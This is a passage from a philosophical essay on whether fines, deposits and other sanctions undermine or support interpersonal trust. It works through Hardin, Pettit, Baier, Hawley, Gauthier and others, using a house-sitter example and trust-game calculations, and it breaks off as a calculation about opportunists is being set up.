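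Hardin did think there was a limit of this kind. Farrell reports in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that, for Hardin, trust doesn't apply when I am holding a gun to your head. I can be very confident that you will do what I want, but not because you wish to stay on good terms with me. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, though, Hardin includes social and institutional constraints among the external motivations for trustworthiness, so he didn't regard all outside pressure this way. The political scientist Margaret Levi, writing about government in 1998, went further and held that institutions can encapsulate citizens' interests, but only if they will produce "the feared sanctions if need be".

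A trustee can also have more than one sufficient reason to cooperate. Hardin (2004) describes very small, close societies in which members punish anyone who takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing. A member may be morally committed to the group and also want to avoid punishment, so that his cooperation is "over-determined". A fine of 20 can similarly over-determine cooperation in the repeated game. A trustee with a discount factor of 0.9 would have returned the money anyway, and the fine doesn't make him value the relationship any less, so he still encapsulates the first player's interest. A trustee may therefore still be trustworthy when a large fine means that the trustor doesn't need to trust him.

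An outside penalty can also weaken the relationship by making the first player easier to replace. The calculation above assumes that nobody deals with the trustee after a breach, which leaves him with 10 a round. Suppose the authority pays the fine of 4 to whoever was cheated, so that strangers have less to lose by taking a chance on him. If they do so in half of all later rounds, and he earns 20 in each of those, he will average 15 after a breach. Although the fine slightly reduces his gain from cheating, he now needs a discount factor of 16/21, or 0.76, to keep faith with the first player, compared with 0.67 when there was no fine.

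There is tentative evidence that this happens. Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cites studies of contracting in which coercive sanctions may have crowded out self-enforcement, the parties' own ways of holding each other to a bargain. He infers that outsiders who are too ready to intervene may leave the parties worse off. But different numbers in the previous paragraph could easily have given the opposite result. If strangers dealt with the trustee in only one round out of ten, he would average 11 after a breach and need a discount factor of 0.64, so the fine would still help.

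Fines and relationships also tend to cover different behaviour. A court would have trouble deciding whether the sitter was kind to the cat, but the owner can decline to ask him back without proving anything.

### One-off dealings and known last rounds

Faulkner objects that Hardin's account works only while an exchange is ongoing. If the owner is about to sell the house, the sitter has no next summer to think about. When two people will deal with each other only once, the trustee has no future dealings to protect. A similar problem arises when a series of dealings has a known end. If both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, the second player has no reason to return anything in the tenth, so he will keep everything, and the first player will therefore send nothing. The second player then has nothing to lose by keeping everything in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning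 applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

This reasoning requires both players to know which round is the last. Most relationships do end, but people seldom know when, and a trustee who thinks another round is likely enough has the same incentive as before. Where the end is known, fines can make up for the shrinking value of the relationship. Assume that the second player values later rounds as much as the current one and keeps faith when he would gain nothing by a breach. In the tenth round a breach would gain him 20, so a fine of 20 is enough to deter him. In the ninth he would also lose 10 by forfeiting the tenth, so a fine of 10 is enough. In the eighth he would lose 10 in each of two later rounds, which cancels the gain of 20, so he needs no fine. The players can therefore cooperate throughout with fines in only the last two rounds. An owner might ask a sitter for a deposit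 only in the sitter's final summer for this reason, though the sitter may find the request strange.

A single dealing with one person may also be part of a longer series with others. Hume noticed this, saying that people return services to keep up the exchange with the same person "or with others". Even if the owner is leaving town for good, the sitter's next client will telephone her for a reference. Encapsulated interest can therefore extend to strangers, but the sitter is now protecting his relationship with future clients, and he will do so only as far as they can find out what he did. Masten and Prüfer (2011), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, similarly say that people with no stake in an ongoing relationship have little incentive to honour a deal, and that every economy has therefore developed institutions to support honest trade. They study how communities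 and courts developed for this purpose.

None of this helps with a stranger whom nobody will ask for a reference, but David Gauthier tried to show that cooperation could be rational even then. In his view, people benefit from being disposed to cooperate on fair terms with others of the same sort, because others won't deal with people who take every advantage. This exclusion is also an informal sanction, but it punishes a disposition rather than a particular breach. Faulkner replies that this argument works only if people can recognise an honest partner. He compares the first player to a blue jay deciding whether to eat a brightly coloured butterfly, which may be a monarch, which is bad for it, or a viceroy, which is good to eat but looks like a monarch. Cheats can similarly learn to look honest, and whether honest people outnumber them depends on the society, so the first player needs evidence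 about her own.

Hardin can admit all this, because he calls encapsulated interest "one of the most important and commonplace" bases for trust, not the only one, in the passage InterPARES Trust quotes. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992), he also rejects the idea that trust arises only in close, repeated relationships. He treats these relationships as one source of the knowledge people use when deciding whether to trust, alongside what they have learned from others. Someone with bad early experiences may trust too little and so miss chances of mutual gain.

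This explains how a person might reasonably take a chance on a stranger, but not why the stranger would honour that trust. If he does so when he has no relationship or reputation to protect, he must have some other motive. *Altruismus, Moralität und Vertrauen* (1992) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which trust is generally hard to establish between egoists who think strategically, but the trustee's altruism or morality can be enough. Many people return money in anonymous games they play only once, so encapsulated interest can't fully explain why people are trustworthy.

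### The wish to be well thought of

In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), Philip Pettit pointed out that people want not only money and goods but also the good opinion of others, and he suggested that this desire for good opinion can motivate people even in a single meeting. Faulkner sets out the argument from a later version, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. When one person openly relies on another, she can show him, and anyone watching, that she thinks he is trustworthy.
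2. He is likely to want her good opinion, and theirs.
3. This gives him a reason to do what she is relying on him to do.

By handing over her keys, the owner gives the sitter a good opinion that he can keep or lose. If he wants to keep it, she may have a reason to rely on him even without prior evidence that he is trustworthy. Losing her good opinion is an informal sanction. Unlike the loss of future work, it doesn't depend on their dealing with each other again, and it takes her no effort to impose because she only has to think less of him.

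In the one-round trust game, if the second player values the first player's good opinion at 20 or more, he will do at least as well by returning 20 as by keeping 40. *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (Pettit, 2004) defines trusting someone, in a rich sense, as showing that you rely on him and expecting this to increase his motive to prove reliable. You might expect this because you believe he is trustworthy, because you believe he seeks esteem, as such a player does, or for both reasons. Pettit doubts that people who have met only on the Internet can have enough evidence for either belief.

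The mechanism is cunning because it can get good conduct out of a rather vain motive. But suppose the sitter finds a note in which the owner has written that she knows nothing about him, but that people behave well if you make them feel trusted. He now realises that she never had a high opinion of him, so he has no good opinion of hers to lose. He may even resent her attempt to manage him. The owner therefore can't explain her reasoning to him without weakening the motive she is counting on. If neighbours saw her give him the keys, he may still want to keep their good opinion, provided they haven't read the note.

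This weakness doesn't affect Hardin's account in the same way. The owner can tell the sitter that she trusts him because he wants to come back next summer. He will probably agree and have as much reason as before to look after the house.

Faulkner has a different objection, that the desire for esteem would make it rational to rely on a complete stranger only if everyone had that desire and it outweighed whatever else the trustee wanted. A trustor who knows nothing about the trustee has no grounds for assuming that it outweighs his other desires. This is a fair objection to Pettit's argument as a general solution to the problem of trust. But the argument still holds as a description of one motive among several, since people clearly do sometimes behave well so that others won't think badly of them. The sitter might value the owner's opinion at 8 and his chance of returning next summer at 12,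 and the two together could be enough to stop him taking 20.

### The sexist employer

Anyone who holds that trustworthiness can come from self-interest has to say which self-interested motives qualify. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod imagines a sexist employer who treats his women employees reasonably well because he wants to keep them, and he wants to keep them because he likes to daydream about having sex with them. They have an interest in not being objectified, but he can ignore it as long as they don't know about the daydreams. He values the relationship and encapsulates enough of their interests to keep it going, so he seems to count as trustworthy on Hardin's account. McLeod thinks he isn't, and that the women would agree if they knew why he employed them. She concludes that encapsulated interest describes only reliability.

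Hardin can partly answer this, because his definition concerns only the trustor's interests in the relevant matter. The women might trust their employer to pay them on time and give them reasonable hours, and he has encapsulated those interests. On Hardin's account, they would be wrong to trust him about how he regards them, because he has not encapsulated their interest in that. But this doesn't quite answer McLeod's point that the employer's reason for treating the women well makes him untrustworthy even when he does treat them well.

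Hardin's account can explain why an employee would be wrong to rely on him if he lost interest in her as she grew older and started to treat her badly. But he would still seem untrustworthy even if his daydreams were perfectly regular, so the problem can't simply be that his motive is unstable.

The example may prove less than it seems to, because the employer's motive is so objectionable. Suppose a baker remembers his customers' names and never sells them stale bread because he wants them to come back. If they learned this, few would feel deceived, and most probably assumed it already. His motive is as self-interested as the employer's, but it doesn't involve treating them in a way they would object to. So one could accept McLeod's verdict on the employer and still hold that a wish to keep a relationship can make someone trustworthy, as long as the trustor could know that person's reason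 for wanting it without feeling wronged. This view adds a condition to Hardin's definition, and it leaves open whether trust, at least between friends, requires a warmer motive than the baker's, such as the goodwill that Baier looks for.

### Whether calculated trust is only calculation

On some views, even the baker's customers don't trust him. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that calculative trust is a contradiction in terms. When a businessman works out that his supplier has too much to lose by cheating him, he has made a sound judgement about risk, and calling it "trust" only causes confusion. Williamson would keep the word for close personal relationships, such as friendship or love, where people don't monitor each other or work out the odds. On this view, Hardin has given a good account of how people judge risk, but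 not of trust.

The Hedgehog Review (2001) makes a similar argument about Baier's plumber, whom she says she trusts to do a non-subversive job. If he does the job badly, she won't hire him again. She will also tell her neighbours not to hire him, complain to the Better Business Bureau (an American body that handles complaints against firms), and perhaps refuse to pay. Both know this, and each knows that the other knows. According to the article, mutual interest brings them together, and their confidence in the system around the exchange keeps it going.

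But not all of these sanctions belong to a system. Baier can end the relationship without anyone's help by refusing to hire him again. The Bureau would pursue any plumber in town, so if Baier would let this one into her basement while she was out but would stay home to watch another, confidence in the Bureau can't explain the difference. She must believe something about this plumber, perhaps that he values her business or takes pride in his work.

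The philosopher Lawrence Becker claimed that trust of Hardin's kind is in the end indistinguishable from knowledge and power. Farrell thinks this is far too simple, because power over people often involves no trust at all, as with the gun. Knowledge of what someone wants is also rarely complete. *Trust in the face of uncertainty* places trust between knowledge and ignorance, where a person knows enough to act but not enough to be certain. A first player who estimates a trustee's discount factor at 0.8 may be wrong, and will lose her money if she is, so even after her calculation she depends on what he is like.

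Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, considers what a concept of trust is for. Philosophers have not found an analysis of trust that fits everyone's intuitions, and he defends accounts that leave the trustee's motives open, partly because of what they can explain. Hardin's account, for example, is more helpful for explaining why merchants send goods to distant partners without advance payment than Williamson's, which centres on friends and lovers.

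To some extent, then, the dispute is about how to use a word. But Williamson is right that calculation can alter a relationship between people who are close. If a woman discovers that her husband has kept estimating how much she would lose by leaving him, and has relied on her only while the estimate was high enough, its accuracy won't reassure her. The plumber would have no such complaint if he found that Baier had relied on him in the same way.

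## Motive: fear of a penalty as a reason for keeping faith

The wife whose husband relied on her having too much to lose could complain that he was counting on the wrong thing about her. The argument from motive extends her complaint to everyone who acts under a penalty:

1. To trust someone is to expect him to act from a certain kind of reason, such as concern for the person who is counting on him.
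2. A sanction gives him a different kind of reason, which is to avoid the penalty.
3. So nobody trusts a person who acts under a sanction.

Unlike the argument from risk, the argument from motive doesn't depend on how much protection the penalty gives. A sitter who looks after the house only to get his deposit back acts for the same reason whether the deposit is $500 or $50.

The philosopher Bernard Williams would have rejected the first premise. As Faulkner reports, Williams listed four general motives for cooperating: fear of sanctions, self-interest in the particular case, a positive view of cooperation, and a positive view of friendly relations. A house-sitter, for example, might fear for his deposit, want to use the owner's piano, believe that people should help one another, or like the owner. Williams thought that trust, in its most basic sense, is a willingness to rely on someone,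 and that this implies expecting the person to have some motive for cooperating, whichever it is.

Williams, however, didn't think a society could function on fear and self-interest alone. He imagined a hunter who has just made a kill and would rather keep it for his family than tell the others. If nobody saw him, he has no penalty to fear, and he will lose meat by being honest. Williams concluded that people have to value truthfulness for its own sake. His argument is a good reason to want people to have better motives than fear, but it doesn't show that trusting them always means expecting such motives.

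### Honest only for the deposit

Suppose the sitter doesn't care about the owner or his promise. Leaving the police aside, only the risk of losing his $500 stops him from selling her silver. He returns the house in perfect order. If the owner wrongly believed he was fond of her, she may well have trusted him, although he didn't deserve it. The argument from motive is more interesting if she knew what he was like. Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it, so let us assume that both know why he is behaving well.

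On Baier's account the owner doesn't trust him, because she isn't relying on his goodwill. But some of Baier's own examples are hard to reconcile with this verdict. She says that we trust our enemies not to fire when we lay down our arms and put out a white flag, and that British police and burglars used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons. An enemy soldier may hold his fire because he fears a court martial, and a burglar may leave his gun at home because carrying it would mean a longer sentence. If those are their motives, Baier should say that we rely on them without trusting them. She allows that the goodwill may be minimal, and perhaps the soldier has a little, but the less goodwill trust requires, the less that goodwill explains why he holds his fire.

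The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections that other philosophers have raised to the goodwill account. One is that we seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well. Another is that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Zac Cogley replies to the second that the trustor must also believe that the trustee owes her goodwill, which the trickster doesn't believe of his victim. Karen Jones at first stretched "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, which would cover a decent stranger, but she later worried that the word then meant little more than some positive motive. None of these revisions covers the sitter's motive, since fear for one's own money is not goodwill towards anyone.

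Jones now holds instead that a trustworthy person treats someone's counting on him to do something as a reason to do it. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold a similar view, on which a trustor expects her evident reliance to "weigh on you as a reason". Suppose the inventory attached to the sitter's deposit lists an orchid but not the skylight. The owner writes from abroad that she no longer cares about the orchid and is counting on him to close the skylight before a storm. If he is thinking only of his $500, he will keep watering the orchid and leave the skylight open. Her reliance doesn't influence him, so on this account he isn't trustworthy.

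Jones holds that a trustworthy person must find the thought that someone is counting on him compelling, though his ultimate motive may be love or duty. She rules out indifference and ill will, because someone who is indifferent to you is unlikely to see your reliance as a reason to do anything. The sitter who fears only for his deposit is indifferent in this way.

Three further accounts put less weight on the trustee's motive, or none. Richard Holton thinks that trust depends on the trustor's stance. To trust someone is to rely on him and take what Holton calls the participant stance towards him, which means treating him as responsible for his actions and being ready to feel betrayed if he lets you down. The owner could take this stance towards the sitter while knowing that he is honest only from fear, since people are often outraged when someone they never thought well of cheats them. She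 might instead regard him and his deposit as merely a security device, in which case she would be relying on him without trusting him.

Katherine Hawley objected that the participant stance isn't enough for trust. Her partner, she wrote, might come to rely on her to make dinner every night and treat her as a responsible person in doing so. He still needn't trust her to make it, and he would have no cause to feel betrayed if she didn't, because she has never agreed to make dinner a matter of trust between them. This objection doesn't apply to the house-sitter, who has given his word.

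Margaret Urban Walker develops Holton's idea by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. Passengers can predict that a bus driver will keep to the speed limit, and they can also hold him responsible for keeping to it, even if they doubt that he will. Walker calls the second kind of expectation normative, and she thinks that trust consists in having such expectations. A person can live up to them from many motives, and her examples include goodwill, pride in one's role, an impersonal sense of obligation and "fear of penalties for poor performance". A driver who slows down only because he is afraid of losing his job has still done what his passengers were entitled to expect of him.

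A normative expectation usually comes with sanctions. According to *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000), groups typically enforce social norms through praise, blame and exclusion, and their members justify these sanctions by appealing to the norm itself. If the owner is ready to feel betrayed, as Holton requires, she is probably also ready to reproach the sitter, and a reproach is an informal sanction. So on these accounts, if sanctions of every kind excluded trust, trust would almost always be ruled out by the expectations it involves. A defender of the motive argument could fairly reply that the owner is ready to blame the sitter but isn't counting on his fear of blame, but would then be conceding that someone can be subject to a sanction without acting from fear of it.

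On Hawley's account, you trust someone to do something if you believe that he has a commitment to do it and that he will do it. You needn't believe that the commitment is his reason. He is trustworthy in that respect if he does what he is committed to doing, "regardless of motive". The commitment needn't be to you. If a friend of your daughter's promises her a lift home from a party, you can trust the friend to keep that promise. For Hawley, then, the sitter who looked after the house as he had committed to do is trustworthy in that respect, even if his motive was fear of losing the deposit.

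Andrew Kirton's objection to Hawley concerns a sailor whose ship had sunk. He was struggling in the water with other enlisted men while the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. He trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They followed it, and he nearly drowned and felt betrayed. He had trusted them to break a commitment, so if they feared punishment for disobeying, that fear gave them a reason not to do what he trusted them to do. Fear of penalties can therefore make people more reliable in keeping their formal commitments but less reliable when others depend on their humanity.

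| Account | What matters for trust | Can the owner trust a sitter who is honest only from fear? |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | His goodwill towards her | No |
| Jones; McGeer and Pettit | Her reliance counts as a reason for him | No |
| Holton | She treats him as responsible and is ready to feel betrayed | Yes, if she takes that attitude |
| Walker | She holds him to what he ought to do | Yes |
| Hawley | He has a commitment and will keep it | Yes |

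### Deterrence-based trust

Management researchers have disagreed about the same case, in slightly different terms. In *Business on a Handshake*, Debra Shapiro, Blair Sheppard and Lisa Cheraskin (1992) described three bases on which companies trust each other: knowledge of how the other party tends to behave, identification with its aims, and deterrence. Under deterrence, a company behaves well because it would lose more by ending the relationship or provoking retaliation than it could gain by cheating. They called the result deterrence-based trust.

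Fear of a penalty covers two different incentives. A supplier who is afraid of losing a customer wants the relationship to continue, and on Hardin's account that wish can ground trust, whereas a supplier who is afraid of a lawsuit may want nothing more to do with the customer. Anyone who calls both suppliers trustworthy because both would lose by cheating adopts what Jones calls a risk-assessment view, on which trusting someone is simply judging that the risk of relying on him is low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard criticism of such views is that they make no attempt to distinguish trust from reliance.

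Denise Rousseau and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, doubted that deterrence produces trust at all. They defined trust as a psychological state in which someone intends to accept vulnerability because of "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". This definition doesn't obviously exclude the frightened sitter. The owner may have no positive expectation of his intentions, but she confidently expects him to behave well, and the definition requires only one of the two. The requirement that she accept vulnerability is the likeliest ground for excluding him, but she remains quite vulnerable even with a $500 deposit. To exclude deterrence because of the trustee's motive, Rousseau and colleagues would have to drop the words "or behavior".

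Calling deterrence a kind of trust can mislead managers. A manager who thinks of a large penalty clause as a source of trust may expect it to bring what trust usually brings. He may then be surprised when his supplier delivers exactly what the clause covers and doesn't mention that the next shipment will be late.

### Trusting someone to care

Walker and Hawley seem right about the bus driver, but their view is less convincing about friendship. Suppose you are in hospital and a friend visits you every day. You later learn that he came only because he was afraid you would tell everyone if he stayed away. You would feel that he had let you down, even though he stayed as long as you could have wished.

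Walker could explain this without giving up her account. You expect a friend to care how you are as well as to turn up, and his visits matter largely as a sign that he cares. Fear can get him to your bedside, but it can't give him the concern that you trusted him to have as his motive. Hawley could say something similar if she agrees that friends are committed to caring about each other, and not just to acting as a caring person would.

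Most patients trust a surgeon to operate well, and they would be content even if she did so because she feared the medical board. Parents usually trust a nanny to be fond of their child as well as to keep him safe. Fear of being sacked for leaving the gate open might well make her shut it, but it wouldn't make her fond of the child.

The argument from motive therefore holds for the frightened sitter if Baier or Jones is right about trust. It fails on Walker's and Hawley's accounts unless the trustor is counting on the trustee to care, and on Holton's unless knowing about the sitter's fear somehow stops the owner from treating him as responsible. Baier's account fits friendship better than it fits the white flag, and Hawley's fits the bus driver better than the hospital visits. These differences give some support to the pluralist view, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,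 that trust takes several forms.

### Care and fear in the same person

Few house-sitters are honest only from fear. More often a sitter likes the owner reasonably well and also wants his $500 back. The conclusion of the argument from motive applies to him too, because he acts under a sanction. We therefore need to ask what the sanction contributes to his good behaviour.

In the trust game, the second player gains 20 by keeping all 40 instead of returning 20. Suppose that he would give up an amount c rather than let her down, and that he would lose a bond of f if he returned nothing. If these two motives simply add up, he returns the money whenever c + f is at least 20. To see what each motive contributes, we can remove one and leave the other as it was. (This assumes that a bond doesn't itself weaken his concern for her, which experimenters have tested.)

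| His concern, c | The bond, f | Without the bond | Without the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | Keeps the money | Returns it |
| 12 | 12 | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| 25 | 25 | Returns it | Returns it |
| 25 | 5 | Returns it | Keeps the money |

When his concern is worth only 5, the bond keeps him honest. He is much like the frightened sitter, though he cares a little more. When his concern is worth 25 and the bond 5, his concern is enough, and the bond would be too small to keep him honest if his concern failed. When each is worth 12, he needs both, so a trustor who knew these figures would be relying partly on his goodwill and partly on his fear. It seems natural to say that she trusts him up to a point.

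At 25 and 25, he would return the money for either reason alone, but that doesn't settle which he acts on. He might think of both and act on them together. He might think only of the first player, in which case the bond would matter only if his concern for her gave out. Or he might think only of the bond, although he would have returned the money for her sake without it. His answers in the table are the same in all three cases. So removing the penalty can show whether he needs it, but not whether it is among his actual reasons.

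If his concern would have been enough to make him return the money, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its second premise. The bond gives him a reason to return the money, but he can have a reason without acting on it. The law gives nearly everyone a reason not to poison their neighbours, and hardly anyone refrains for that reason. Even on Baier's account, the first player can trust someone whose goodwill is sufficient and whose bond would matter only if that goodwill failed, because she can count on his goodwill. She can probably also trust him if he acts on both reasons together. Baier doesn't think the shopkeeper's concern for his profits prevents his customers from trusting him.

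The man who thinks only of the bond is harder to judge. Jones could call him trustworthy if he would have been moved by the fact that the first player is counting on him, had he considered it. The orchid and skylight examples would test this fairly. But a friend who thought only of your reproaches on his way to see you in the hospital would still disappoint you, even if he would have come anyway.

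### Sanctions on standby

The idea of a standby motive comes from Pettit. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, explains it with Pettit's comparison to a ball that rolls between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts as long as it runs straight, but they would keep it on course if it began to swerve. Pettit thinks that self-interest usually controls people's conduct in this way. Most of the time they do what is customary or fair without asking what they will gain. They start to think about their own interests only when the customary course threatens to harm those interests too much. They may then also remember the disapproval or other penalties they would face for abandoning it, and so keep to it.

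Many house-sitters roughly fit a pattern in which concern for the owner keeps them honest when the temptation is small, and fear of a penalty is also needed when it is larger. Suppose a sitter would forgo up to $200 rather than let the owner down, and is certain to lose his $500 deposit if he steals anything. A dealer offers him $100 for a silver frame, and he refuses without thinking about the deposit. When the dealer offers $300 for the camera, his concern for the owner is no longer enough and he is tempted, but he remembers the deposit and refuses. If the dealer offers $5,000 for the painting, he will take it, since his concern and the deposit together are worth only $700 to him.

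On Baier's account the owner can trust the sitter with the frame, and the deposit is only a backup. With the camera she needs the deposit as well, at least if he gets such an offer, and with the painting the deposit is too small to protect her. His concern for her can be real even if $300 could overcome it, because almost everyone's goodwill has limits. Baier says that anyone who depends on another's goodwill is "necessarily vulnerable to the limits of that good will". If trust required a motive that no temptation could overcome, it would be rare even between friends. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the sitter's concern is strong enough for the temptations he is likely to face, which for most sitters don't include an offer from a dealer.

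Hindriks thinks that self-interest is on standby less often than Pettit supposes. One of Pettit's examples is a golfer who reconsiders her membership when her club raises its fees, but stays because she remembers how useful the club has been for meeting professional contacts. Pettit thinks self-interest takes over only at this point. Hindriks replies that people commonly compare the fees of different clubs before joining one, so self-interest was probably at work from the start. Pettit also suggests that slave owners kept slaves largely from habit and considered the cost of giving them up only when critics challenged the practice. Hindriks makes the same objection here, because slaves were cheap labour and their owners had bought them in a market.

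A house-sitter who has left a deposit may say sincerely that he never thought about it. But if he chose the house over another because its owner asked for a smaller deposit, he did think about it when he took the job. Hindriks rejects the assumption that people are usually aware of self-interest when it explains what they do. The sitter could be unusually careful with the china without noticing that the deposit is part of the reason.

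Hindriks mainly objects that Pettit lets only one motive explain any given action, whereas rules and self-interest often work together. If Hindriks is right, fewer sanctions are purely on standby, and more people act from both motives at once. Trust is still possible in such cases, because it doesn't require the sanction to have no influence. The sitter's concern for the owner can be enough to keep him honest even if he also thinks about the deposit now and then.

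The mixture of motives can also change over time. Hindriks cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who argues that people typically conform to a new norm because of sanctions and later come to regard it as legitimate. Once the norm is well established, sanctions have little to do with why they conform. The sitter might worry about the deposit during his first summer and have forgotten by his fifth that the owner still holds it. His early fear doesn't count against him now, just as being punished for lying as a child doesn't count against an honest adult.

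### Designing penalties for knaves

If a penalty can support better motives or replace them, its design matters. In *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, Brennan (2000) quotes David Hume's maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim but his own interest. The reasoning is that a penalty strong enough to control a knave will also control everyone else. An owner who followed the maxim would set the deposit as if the sitter did not care about her.

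In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (2012), Pettit asks what principles of social regulation follow from the best version of rational choice theory. He distinguishes strategies centred on people who would break the rules from strategies centred on people who would comply anyway. Hume's maxim belongs to the first group. Pettit worries that sanctions aimed at potential offenders may also change how everyone else behaves. People who had been doing the right thing without thinking of themselves may start to work out what it is worth to them.

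This gives a reason to prefer some penalties to others of the same size. Suppose the owner calls every evening, asks about the plants and the locks, and deducts $10 for each fault. A sitter who makes one mistake a day would lose $300 over thirty days. The owner could instead hold a $300 deposit and not mention it until she returns. The nightly deductions make the sitter think about money every day, even if he would have watered the plants out of kindness. He may not think about the deposit unless something tempts him. In Pettit's terms, the deposit can let self-interest stay on standby, while the deductions make that hard.

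A penalty for knaves still has a use, because some people are knaves. An owner who has never met the sitter can't be sure that the sitter has better motives to protect, and a penalty mild enough to leave such motives undisturbed may be too weak to stop a thief. This is a difficulty for Pettit's approach, because on first meeting an owner often can't tell the people who most need a strong sanction from those whose better motives it might undermine.

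### Lending a teenager the car

Therapeutic trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car although they think he may well misuse it, is awkward for the argument from motive. The argument's first premise is that people who trust expect the trustee to act from the right kind of reason, but these parents only hope that their son will come to do so. Walker's distinction helps here, because the parents don't predict that their reliance on him will lead him to drive carefully, but they do expect it of him and will hold him responsible if he doesn't.

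Suppose the parents add that their son will lose the car for a month if he isn't home by midnight. He comes home at ten to twelve, entirely because of the threat. On Jones's account he hasn't been trustworthy, because their reliance on him didn't influence him. But his parents could still have been trusting him in the therapeutic sense, because they never assumed that their reliance was already enough to motivate him. They could say without contradiction that he ought to come home because they are counting on him, that he might not, and that there will be a penalty if he is late.

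It is less clear whether the penalty helps the parents. It might get their son home on time often enough to form a habit, which he could later come to see as his own standard, much as Bicchieri describes. Or he might learn only to avoid being late. Therapeutic trust could achieve little if the penalty were very severe, because the son could meet every demand without thinking about his parents, and they lent him the car partly so that he would have to think about them.

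One could also doubt that therapeutic trust is trust. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, observes that people can trust someone to build up his self-esteem or avoid hurting his feelings, or because their role as parents requires it. Those are reasons for wanting to trust him, but none is a reason to think he will drive carefully. Parents who have no other reasons may only be acting as if they trusted him. If so, therapeutic trust is no counterexample to the motive argument, but the parents can still use a penalty while they wait for something better.

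### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier's cooperator is a hard case because self-interest gives him a disposition that then restrains his self-interest. As Faulkner explains, Gauthier contrasts straightforward maximisers, who do whatever benefits them most, with constrained maximisers, who consider other people's interests as long as those people reason in the same way. In the trust game, a straightforward maximiser keeps the 40, while a constrained maximiser returns 20 even if he could keep it without anyone ever finding out. Gauthier describes the rational outcome as one that couldn't be better for one person without being worse for another, but this is also true when the second player keeps everything, because the first player can't receive more unless the second receives less. The constrained maximiser returns half because he is also disposed to cooperate on fair terms.

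A constrained maximiser, who keeps faith, earns more than a straightforward maximiser, who cheats, only if people recognise and exclude cheats often enough. Suppose that first players always recognise a constrained maximiser and send him their money, so that he earns 20 in every game. They recognise a straightforward maximiser with probability r. When they do, they keep their money and he is left with 10, and when they don't, he takes 40. On average he earns 10r + 40(1 − r), which is less than 20 only if r is greater than two thirds. He averages 16 if they recognise him eight times in ten, and 25 if they recognise him only half the time.

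The constrained maximiser's penalty for cheating is exclusion from future dealings. If that penalty vanished for a single game, he would still return the money, so fear of exclusion isn't his reason for returning it. This makes him look more trustworthy than the frightened sitter. But that fear is his reason for having the disposition to act this way. If people stopped excluding cheats altogether, he would lose that reason, and he might keep the disposition from habit or reconsider it.

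Perhaps he has something like the minimal goodwill that Baier mentions, since he considers other people's interests when he acts. If he has made a promise and keeps it, he also meets Hawley's condition. It is less clear that he responds to someone's counting on him, because that depends on what he thinks of her. If he decides that the first player is a straightforward maximiser who sent him money only because she thought he would be soft enough to return some, he will feel free to keep it all. Faulkner objects that a trustworthy disposition doesn't switch on and off like this. A trustworthy person might keep the money for some weightier reason, but he would still give weight to the fact that she had depended on him.

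Williams thought that arguments of this type could not succeed, because they start from what is good for the individual. At most they show that people benefit from acting as if trustworthiness were valuable in itself. A constrained maximiser acts that way, but so does a careful fraud who returns the 20 in every game until he finds one where he is sure nobody will know if he keeps it.

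## Evidence: what can be learned about people who act under a penalty

Until the fraud finds that game, the people he deals with can't tell him from an honest man, because both have returned the money every time. According to the argument from evidence, penalties create the same problem wherever they apply. Trust grows when people see others behave well even though they could gain by behaving badly. If a penalty gives everyone a strong reason to behave well, honest and dishonest people act the same way. An owner whose sitter has behaved well for ten summers has then learned only that the deposit works, and she never gets grounds for trusting him.

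Unlike the argument from motive, this argument can apply to a sitter with excellent motives. He may be devoted to the owner and never think about his $500, but she can't find that out by checking that her silver is still there.

### Kimel's veil

The legal philosopher Dori Kimel makes a version of this argument in his book *From Promise to Contract*. Suppose a friend promises to help you move house on Saturday. If he turns up, you learn something about what he thinks of you, and because you didn't book a removal firm, he learns something about what you think of him. Kimel regards this exchange as part of the value of promising. If the law will enforce the promise, both people have strong reasons not to let each other down, whatever they feel. *Separating Contract and Promise* (Bagchi 2011) quotes Kimel's claim that enforceability casts "a thick and all-encompassing veil" over the parties'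 motives and attitudes. Keeping a contract, or relying on one, is then "largely devoid of expressive content".

A penalty obscures the trustor's motives as well as the trustee's. An owner who gives her keys to a sitter without taking a deposit shows some confidence in him. If she takes a large deposit, he can't tell whether she thinks well of him or would have given the keys to anybody.

Under English law, many promises between people who are close carry no legal penalty. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), a case between spouses, Lord Justice Atkin placed promises made within the home outside contract law. As Saprai explains, the case gave rise to the doctrine that a promise becomes a contract only if the parties also intend it to be legally enforceable. Since the law does not penalise a husband for breaking such a domestic promise, his wife can still learn something about him from whether he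 keeps it.

Even where the law applies, keeping a contract is often a sign of more than fear of being sued. Hardly anyone would sue over a $40 loan, so a borrower who repays one could probably have kept the money without facing a lawsuit, and the lender learns something about him. According to Anidjar, in *Rethinking Interpersonal Trust in Short-Term Contracts*, the theory of efficient breach assumes that legal liability is a person's only reason to perform a contract. On that assumption, performance could never be a sign of anything else.

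### What one kept promise is worth

We can calculate how much a penalty hides the difference between trustworthy people and opportunists. Suppose half of all potential partners are trustworthy and always keep faith. The other half are opportunists, who keep faith 20 per cent of the time without a penalty and 90 per cent of the time with one.

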